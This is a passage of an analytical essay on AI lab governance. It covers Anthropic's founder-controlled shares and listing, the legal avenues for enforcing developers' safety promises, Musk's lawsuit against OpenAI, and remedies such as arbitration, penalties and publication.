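Employees are not a fully independent check on founders who are also their bosses. Someone who has just asked Dario Amodei for more computing power may hesitate to vote against him. But OpenAI's staff revolted in 2023 without any formal vote, and they had a large share sale at stake. A secret vote weighted by charitable pledges would at least give mission-minded employees more say than those who mainly want the share price to rise.

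An override could also protect the mission. A government might press the trustees to elect directors who would weaken Anthropic's limits on military use, or the trustees might gradually choose successors who care less about safety. The founders and employees could then restore the trust's original purpose. But they could use the same rule to remove trustees who were right to stop a dangerous release. A six-month waiting period for any override would make it harder to use during a dispute over one model, while still allowing stockholders to correct a trust that had gone badly wrong.

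### Arguments about the founders' share

Anthropic argued that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They have worked together for years and left OpenAI over a disagreement about how to develop AI. Anthropic spread power among seven people, whereas SpaceX concentrated it in Elon Musk when it listed its shares in June 2026. A founder who wanted to abandon the mission would have to persuade at least three others.

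The share also fills a gap left by the trust, which elects most of the directors but generally has no vote on matters that go to all stockholders, such as shareholder proposals. Without Class F, a group of funds could have bought enough Class A shares to win those votes and elect the remaining three directors. Anthropic has warned that the structure could make an unwanted merger or the removal of directors more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relayed a CNBC report. The structure is largely meant to provide this protection, because Anthropic may want to delay a profitable model.

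Anthropic's leaders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces their personal reward for taking risks. The listing valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. Suppose a delay cuts that value by 5%, or $75 billion. The founders hold about a tenth of the company, so their shares lose about $7.5 billion. With the pledge, they bear $1.5 billion of that loss and their charities bear the other $6 billion. They would still have good reasons to dislike the delay, especially if they care a lot about what the charities would have done with the money.

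The first objection is that the trust was supposed to make Anthropic answer to people who did not run it, but the late addition gave a majority of the general votes to seven people, including its chief executive and president. Stockholders cannot remove those two from the board if the founders oppose it. The directors whom the trust elects could still dismiss the chief executive, but he would keep his place in Founder LLC as long as he remained eligible, and the founders could use their votes to hinder the new management.

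The founders could also resign and take staff with them, as they did at OpenAI. Under the new structure, both groups could lose control rights by leaving. If leaving made founders ineligible and fewer than three remained, Class F would eventually end, and employees who joined a rival would lose their Class E votes. But they would all keep their cash-flow rights, because neither rule would take away the shares that make them rich. The trust's directors would therefore face much the same problem as OpenAI's did in 2023.

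The founders' safety role also conflicts with their business plan. According to Thezvi's summary of the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Founders who believe this could sincerely conclude that a pause would harm the mission by putting a less careful company ahead. Investors would usually be glad to agree, so only the trust would be likely to object, and the founders' 50.1% does not help it.

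Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company, which adds to the founders' influence by exempting it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trustees still elect their own directors, but a nominating committee can influence their choice by finding and vetting the candidates.

Founders who want this much control have a strong reason to take it before a listing. Seven years after going public, Cloudflare, an internet security company, proposed new shares that would preserve its founders' control, and the founders ended up in Delaware's Court of Chancery, according to The Legal 500. Anthropic's new stockholders knew about Class F before they bought, so they could pay less or refuse to invest, although people whose pension funds buy every share in an index will have had little choice.

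### The listing

Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that investors ordered almost seven times the number of shares available. Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 on 18 November, above its advertised range of $70 to $78, and trading began the next day. The sale closed on 20 November. Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks had used their full option to buy extra shares, so the final amount was larger than the $107.3 billion reported at pricing.

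| Part of the sale | Shares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| New shares sold by Anthropic | 956.4 million | $79.4 billion |
| Shares sold by the founders | 23.6 million | $2.0 billion |
| Extra new shares bought by the banks | 147.0 million | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale to six technology companies | Not part of the public offering | $26.0 billion |
| Total | | About $119.5 billion |

Anthropic received about $117.6 billion of this, before fees. The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, so several of Anthropic's suppliers now own more of the company. The founders sold less than 2% of their shares.

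Investors may have disliked the governance and bought shares anyway because they expected Anthropic to grow so fast, so the strong demand does not show whether they approved of it. The shares opened at $111.50, so a buyer who had demanded a discount for weak voting rights would already have made a large profit.

Before the listing, investors who disliked a safety decision could complain in private, but it was hard for them to sell. Now shares can be sold within seconds, and everyone can see the effect on the price. But most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days before they can sell all their shares, and the founders and the largest holders up to 365. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. If Anthropic announced a long pause in March 2027, many employees' remaining shares would lose value before they could sell them.

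On the day trading began, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would not rush to train or release AI systems before it was confident they were safe and people could still control them. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His promise went further than the filing, which thezvi had read as a willingness to slow down only if the whole industry did. With more than $100 billion of new money, Anthropic can better afford to keep the promise. Public stockholders cannot vote him out for keeping it, and only the trust's directors have the power inside the company to remove him if he breaks it.

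## Who can enforce the terms (2024 to 2026)

Amodei made his promise to the public, but a member of the public could not sue Anthropic simply for breaking it. The kind of term determines who can sue and what they can ask a court to do.

| Who can sue | What gives them standing | What a court could order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party to a contract | The contract | Damages, or occasionally performance of the promise | The parties can agree to drop the term |
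| A stockholder of a public benefit corporation | A large enough holding | A halt to a decision, or less often damages | Directors have wide discretion |
| A donor to a charity | A gift made for a specific purpose | Repayment to the charity, or new leaders | The donor must prove the purpose and sue in time |
| A trust's enforcer | The trust agreement | Trustees to do their duty, or their removal | The enforcer may not care about the trust's purpose |
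| An attorney general | Public office | An injunction, penalties, or protection of charitable assets | Few staff, and other interests to weigh |
| An auditor | Its own agreement with the developer | Access, or damages | No right to stop a release |

### Contracts, stockholders and auditors

Courts usually remedy a breach of contract by awarding the injured party money. This works well for unpaid rent but badly for safety terms. Suppose a developer promises an investor four weeks of testing and releases the model after two. If the model sells well and nothing goes wrong, the investor has lost nothing, so damages would be close to zero. A more useful remedy is specific performance, where a court orders a party to do what it promised.

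The Legal 500 calls such orders rare for signed merger agreements but describes a recent one. The data company Verisk agreed to buy AccuLynx for $2.35 billion, then tried to withdraw because a condition of the sale had failed. Delaware's Court of Chancery found that Verisk's own conduct had caused the failure and ordered it to complete the purchase. The state's Supreme Court affirmed the order in October 2026. By the same reasoning, a developer that blocked a capability test might be unable to argue that, without a result, no trigger had occurred. But a judge would find it much harder to supervise months of safety work than to check whether a sale has closed.

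Stockholders of a public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance profit, the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, those suing must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

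Anthropic's listing therefore let far more people bring this claim. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) puts the company's valuation in its May funding round at $965 billion, so 2% was worth about $19 billion. At the listing price of $83, about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million, are enough to sue. OpenAI is still private, and 2% of it was worth about $17 billion at its March valuation, so few people besides its largest investors could sue.

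Such a claim would still be hard to win. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. If there is no conflict, getting the balance wrong does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise, so a company can usually protect its directors from paying damages. An investor could also use the law to argue that a long pause gave too little weight to profit.

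The ownership threshold applies only to claims about balancing. Stockholders with smaller holdings can bring other claims, including claims about changes to who controls the company. In October 2026 Meta announced an issue of nonvoting shares that would help preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control, and a stockholder challenged it in court within a week.

The company and certain groups of stockholders could enforce Anthropic's trust agreement in its original form. They would be more likely to complain about trustees who sacrificed too much profit than about trustees who were too relaxed about safety. If trustees neglected the public's interests, someone with standing would have to be willing to sue even though doing so might lower the value of their own shares.

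METR could sue Anthropic for breaking a binding promise of access, but not for releasing a model that METR considered dangerous. METR takes no fee, so it would have little financial loss to claim and would need a court order restoring its access. A company can give outside checks more legal weight through its charter. Delaware lets a public benefit corporation require periodic third-party certification in its charter or bylaws, and stockholders could then object if the company skipped it.

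### Musk's case against OpenAI

A donor has no contract with a charity in the usual sense and owns no shares in it. Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $5 million a quarter at first and $12.7 million for office rent. He first sued in a San Francisco state court in February 2024, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, and filed a federal case that August. He claimed he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology freely available as open source.

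Much of Musk's evidence came from 2017, when the founders were discussing how to raise more money. That September, he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman also said he wanted to continue with it. But in November Brockman wrote in his private notes that they could not say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A B-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.

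In 2019 OpenAI moved its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed into its new capped-profit partnership. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the partnership's terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk did not reply to either. Nothing in the pre-trial evidence suggested that Altman had told Musk how high the profit cap was or how much OpenAI was transferring.

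OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that the money came without conditions, so Musk did not "have a charitable trust to enforce", Michigan Public (2026) reported. OpenAI also said that its mission had not changed, that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company, and that he sued only after founding a competitor. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit business, which had created value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

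The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had to answer several legal questions before anyone could decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

| When | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Could Musk sue over alleged self-dealing by OpenAI's directors? | No, because he no longer had a role at OpenAI |
| March 2025 | Should the court block the restructuring before a trial? | No, because whether a charitable trust existed was "a toss-up" |
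| January 2026 | Could a donor sue to enforce a charitable trust? | Yes |
| January 2026 | Did Musk have enough evidence for a trial? | Yes |
| May 2026 | Had Musk sued in time? | No |

Fortune (2025) reported the self-dealing ruling, and Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported the refusal to block the restructuring. None of the five rulings settled whether OpenAI had made binding promises to Musk or broken them.

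### Why a donor could sue

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide Musk's four remaining claims against it without a trial. It argued that a donor has no standing to enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk had given up any interest in the money by donating through intermediaries. Some of the intermediaries were donor-advised funds, which legally own the money they receive but take the donor's advice on where to send it.

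In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers traced how California's law on enforcing charitable trusts had changed. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce one. In *Holt*, the state's Supreme Court extended the right to people with a "special interest" in the trust, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official. In a 2005 case, the court let a donor sue after UCLA failed to hire someone qualified for the professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor had paid for.

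The *Restatement*, an influential summary of American trust law, once ruled out suits by a trust's founder, but its newer edition expressly allows them. Gonzalez Rogers followed the newer edition and treated Musk as the founder of the alleged trust. She also held that he had standing even though he gave through intermediaries, because they had passed on the money as he advised. If using intermediaries removed standing, donors could not enforce many charitable gifts.

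Musk still had to prove what he had given the money for. A gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. The judge found a genuine dispute over whether Musk had attached his two conditions. A one-page gift agreement naming both conditions could have avoided much of this argument. It could also have specified whether a subsidiary with capped profits would break them.

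In the same order, the judge let Musk pursue a claim that Microsoft had knowingly helped OpenAI break its duties. OpenAI had assured Microsoft by contract that their partnership broke no obligation to anyone else. But in a 2018 email, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, had asked whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans, and wrote that he could not imagine they had funded it for that purpose. The judge thought a jury could infer from this and other evidence that Microsoft knew of the alleged breach. A written assurance from a developer may therefore not protect an investor that suspects the developer of abandoning its mission.

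### A verdict on timing

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk asked for more than $130 billion to be paid to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the restructuring reversed. One of his experts attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, or about $3,500 for every dollar he gave.

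On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Timing was the first question on the verdict form, and their answer meant they did not need to consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises or Microsoft had helped. They also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

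International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates of August 2021 and August 2022 for the first two claims, which match the three-year limit for breach of charitable trust and the two-year limit for unjust enrichment. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that OpenAI pointed to the creation of the for-profit partnership in 2019. It did not help Musk that in September 2020, before both cut-off dates, he had written that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

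Time limits are a particular problem when an organisation changes gradually. Suppose a charity moves a tenth of its assets into a company every year for ten years. A donor who sues after the first transfer may look unreasonable, because 90% of the assets are still in the charity, but one who waits until most have gone may be too late to challenge the early transfers.

But without time limits, donors could hold a claim back until it became far more valuable. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, accused Musk of doing this so he could use the claim as a weapon against a competitor. Investors had put billions into OpenAI while Musk waited, so a threat to reverse its structure could have cost them far more in 2026 than in 2019. This resembles hold-up, even if the person making the threat believes in the charity's mission.

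### The state of the appeal

The jury was only advisory, so the verdict needed the approval of the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, who formally adopted it on 20 May. Musk's lawyer said he planned to appeal, but a losing party must normally wait until the court has dealt with the whole case. On 19 May, Musk had asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By October the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. His company xAI filed an appeal in the meantime, but in a different lawsuit, about trade secrets.

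Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeal courts usually defer to a trial court's findings of fact, and the date Musk learned of the alleged breach is largely a question of fact. The jury's unanimity may matter less on appeal because its verdict was advisory. Shari Diamond, a law professor, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. If the appeal court revived Musk's claims, OpenAI could again argue that donors have no right to sue, so even the ruling in Musk's favour on that question is not secure.

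In the rest of the case, Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft used exclusive licences, exclusive computing contracts and limits on investors to shut out rivals. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but has asked for fuller arguments before deciding. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

### What the attorneys general can do

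If OpenAI broke its 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, he could ask a court to enforce it and would not face the argument over standing that took up much of Musk's case. He could prove a missed deadline, such as failing to give 21 days' notice of a change in control, much more easily than a director's motives in a safety decision. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could argue that OpenAI accepted her conditions in exchange for her not opposing the restructuring.

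Blocking a proposal that OpenAI had properly announced would be harder. If the foundation gave Bonta notice that it would surrender its control of the company's board, he would probably have to show that its directors were breaching their duty to the charity, because the memorandum leaves that choice to the foundation. To stop the change before a trial, he would also have to persuade a judge that he was likely to win, which Musk failed to do in March 2025.

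Bonta would have some advantages over Musk, including signed terms and a right to information. When Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring, she recognised the public interest in preventing an unlawful restructuring and offered to hold an early trial that autumn. But Musk's trial began more than a year after her ruling, and OpenAI had restructured by then. An attorney general who could not stop a change in time might have to ask a court to reverse it after new investors had bought shares.

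OpenAI had also argued that California's law on charitable assets did not apply to it because the nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed because OpenAI had built up its assets and did most of its work in California. OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in the state therefore makes it easier for Bonta to enforce the other promises.

Bonta's lawsuit of November 2026 alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. These claims can succeed without proof that OpenAI broke the memorandum, and they let him seek civil penalties as well as an injunction. But winning might not establish how much authority the safety committee has or what the mission-only rule requires. A court would have to rule on the 2025 conditions to settle those questions.

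### Pressure outside court

Musk's 2017 threat to stop donating to OpenAI got a response within a day, much faster than any of his lawsuits did. He ended his quarterly payments but kept paying the rent after receiving the assurances he wanted. The threat did not produce a binding commitment, and it became less effective once OpenAI found other funding. Microsoft's first investment, $1 billion, was about 26 times Musk's total contributions.

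Staff can withhold their labor, which is harder to replace. OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, whereas the departure of Anthropic's founders a few years earlier did not stop OpenAI from becoming more commercial. A threat to leave works best if many people make it together and the company can still give them what they want. Staff would use that threat to get what they want, which may not be what a safety term requires.

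Publicity was probably the most lasting result of Musk's trial. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation, said that the worst evidence about OpenAI's governance was now permanently public and that a ruling on timing did not change that. Zico Kolter also testified about delays that OpenAI's safety committee had requested. Investors, staff and attorneys general can use what became public to decide what to ask for next, although publicity cannot force a company to change.

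Evaluators can refuse to endorse a company's conclusions. The closest public example is from May 2026, when METR criticized Anthropic's report on automated AI research. Anthropic did not have to withdraw the model as a result. A refusal would have more force if an insurer, a major customer or a law required the evaluator's approval before release.

Customers can also apply pressure, and a government customer can go much further than a private one. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to permit two uses of its models, and in March the US defence department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A private customer could have bought from a rival, but could not have given Anthropic an official label that might deter others. AllMind, citing court records, reports that a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin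 found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment and denied it the due process required by the Fifth. In early September, the government's appeal against the injunction was on hold while another court considered a separate designation. Anthropic won by relying on constitutional limits that apply to the government, so it could not use them against a supplier such as Amazon.

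### Arbitration, penalties and publication

Companies can agree to send disputes to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision binds them. They could choose one who understands AI and require a decision within ten days, which would help in a dispute just before a launch. But normally only the parties can start an arbitration, and they often keep it confidential. If an arbitrator had heard Musk's dispute with OpenAI, the public might never have seen Brockman's notes or heard Kolter's testimony. The contract could let an outside evaluator bring a complaint and require the arbitrator to publish each decision with trade secrets removed.

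A penalty paid to a third party could give that party a reason to watch for breaches. Under the UCLA donor's agreement, the gift would go to another California medical school if UCLA did not meet the conditions. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay a research charity $800 million if it released a model without an agreed test. If skipping the test would earn the developer $500 million, the penalty would make skipping it unprofitable.

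However, the charity might accept $300 million to waive the penalty in advance, because it receives nothing if the developer runs the test. The developer would still make $200 million by skipping the test. The contract would need to give the power to waive the penalty to someone who could not share in the payment, such as an attorney general. American courts also often refuse to enforce a penalty that greatly exceeds the harm it is meant to compensate, and the harm from a missed test is hard to estimate.

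The recipient's independence also matters. Musk wanted the money to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, which owned about 26% of the company. If the company had paid the whole $134 billion, the nonprofit would have borne about $35 billion of the cost through its shares. The two organisations had nearly the same directors, so unless the directors changed, mostly the same people would have controlled the money before and after the payment.

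Publishing the terms costs less than either remedy and lets staff, journalists and rivals notice a breach. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on its progress towards its public purpose, measured by standards that its own board adopts. The corporation has to publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require this. Companies object that publishing the terms can expose trade secrets, but they can redact the most sensitive details, as Anthropic did in its exhibits.

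A company that expects outsiders to hold it to every word may also write vaguer promises. In 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft published the phrase "appropriate safety guardrails", which is hard to contradict because it commits them to so little. Publishing a change can weaken a later legal claim, because it is harder for the claimant to say they did not know about it. Musk argued that OpenAI's public announcements had been too "bare bones" to reveal what was happening, but the jury found that he had waited too long to sue.
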